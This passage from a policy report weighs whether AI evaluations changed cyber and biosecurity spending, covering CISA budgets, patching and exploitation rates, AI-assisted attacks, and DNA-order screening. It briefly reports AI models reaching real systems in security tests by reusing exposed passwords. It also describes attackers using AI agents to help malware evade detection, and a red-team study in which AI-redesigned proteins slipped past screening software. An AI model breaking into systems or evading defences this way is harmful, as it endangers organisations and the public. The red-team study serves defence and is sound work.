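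Money also doesn't guarantee access to the best tools. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the US government was deciding which NATO allies could use Mythos. An ally that had read the test results and set aside a budget might still have been unable to buy the model. In November OpenAI announced it would work with NATO on finding software flaws and responding to incidents, which gives the alliance a second source.

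### The budgets of the cyber agencies

In its May 2025 budget request, the White House proposed cutting $491 million, or about 17%, from the 2026 financial year budget of CISA, which runs the catalogue of exploited flaws. It said the aim was to return CISA to its core mission and end its work on misinformation.

The proposal came 11 months before Mythos Preview, so it wasn't a judgement on that model. It was also only a request, since Congress decides what agencies get. Still, the reasons behind it had little to do with how well AI could hack, and a budget set mainly by other political disputes won't rise or fall closely with AI test results.

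In Britain, outsiders can't easily make even this comparison. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government funds its intelligence agencies through a single account, so the public can't see whether the NCSC's budget changed after an AISI test, even when the NCSC's response to the test is public.

### Did attacks increase?

This activity might look like an overreaction if attacks hadn't increased. As described earlier, Martin reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks in September, then a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by late November. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while remaining a small share of the total.

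The French technology site Clubic reported in November, citing VulnCheck, that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. This doesn't show that attacks doubled, because attackers may use more flaws to carry out the same number of attacks.

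The flaws that Anthropic found look less dangerous so far than flaws in general. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to the company and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six. Two or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time at that rate, so the difference may be real, but the evidence is thin. Many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

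There are at least three ways to explain why attacks didn't rise as fast as patching:

- Defenders overreacted, and fixed many flaws that nobody would have used.
- The patches worked, and prevented attacks that would otherwise have happened.
- Attackers were slow to adopt the new tools, and the rise was still to come.

Defenders can't know beforehand which flaws attackers will choose, so the low rate of exploitation doesn't prove that they are overreacting. Suppose each patch costs a hospital $1,000 to install, attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws somewhere, and one in ten of those would be used against this hospital. Patching everything is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than about $714,000, as it clearly would for a hospital that stands to lose $5 million. If only one in 100 would be used against it, the break-even loss rises to about $7.1 million, and the same hospital should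 patch selectively.

To find out whether patching prevented attacks, researchers would need to compare organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that didn't. If both groups suffered equally few attacks, patching can't explain the low numbers. There should be plenty of slow organisations to study. Patches are being released at a record rate, but they don't protect organisations that haven't installed them, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

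Delay fits the timing best. AISI estimated that open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed ones after four to seven months. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so attackers would have had something similar between August and November, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But cheap open models were only one of the causes the NCSC named, and investigators may simply have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Patching could have prevented some attacks in those months, so the rise doesn't rule out the second explanation.

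The known incidents raise a different concern about where the money went. GAO describes an attack in February 2026 by a person with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Finding more software flaws would not have stopped this attack. Martin also reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

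GAO describes a more sophisticated case. In June, investigators found an attacker using several AI agents to test malware against different security products and make it harder to detect. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that AI also played a part in recent break-ins to US and Canadian systems. These few cases can't show which method is most common, but they are a good reason for a hospital to finish installing multi-factor authentication before it pays for an AI search of its software.

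### DNA screening

Biology offers a smaller but more encouraging example. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers tested the software that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders. They used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer, so that the sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. The software missed many of them. The researchers privately warned its makers, several of whom released improved versions before the results became public. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work.

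Nobody made the proteins, so the test couldn't show how many would have been harmful. But it was a much better guide to action than a general score for biological knowledge, because it found a weakness in a particular defence and the results went straight to the few organisations that could repair it. It easily meets the first two conditions for influence, and probably the third, since the makers had little reason to fix a weakness they didn't know about. An update to one screening program can protect every company that uses it, whereas Glasswing has to reach hundreds of separate projects.

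The remaining weakness is coverage, since 20% of DNA orders go unscreened, according to the expert estimate mentioned earlier. If orders for these designs were spread evenly across the market, screening would catch 97% of the other 80%, or about 78% of the total. Perfect software would add about 2 percentage points, while extending the existing software to every company would add about 19. The gain from wider coverage is probably larger than that, because an attacker would look for a company that doesn't screen.

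Wider coverage depends on rules, which have changed more slowly than the software. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, but they missed the August deadline. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The EU's legal requirement was still a proposal when RAND estimated its costs and benefits in 2026.

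The AI Action Plan links screening to the risks of AI, but it doesn't base the policy on a particular test result. The clearest example of AI evaluations leading to spending on biological defence is still the safeguards that AI developers added to their own models in 2025.
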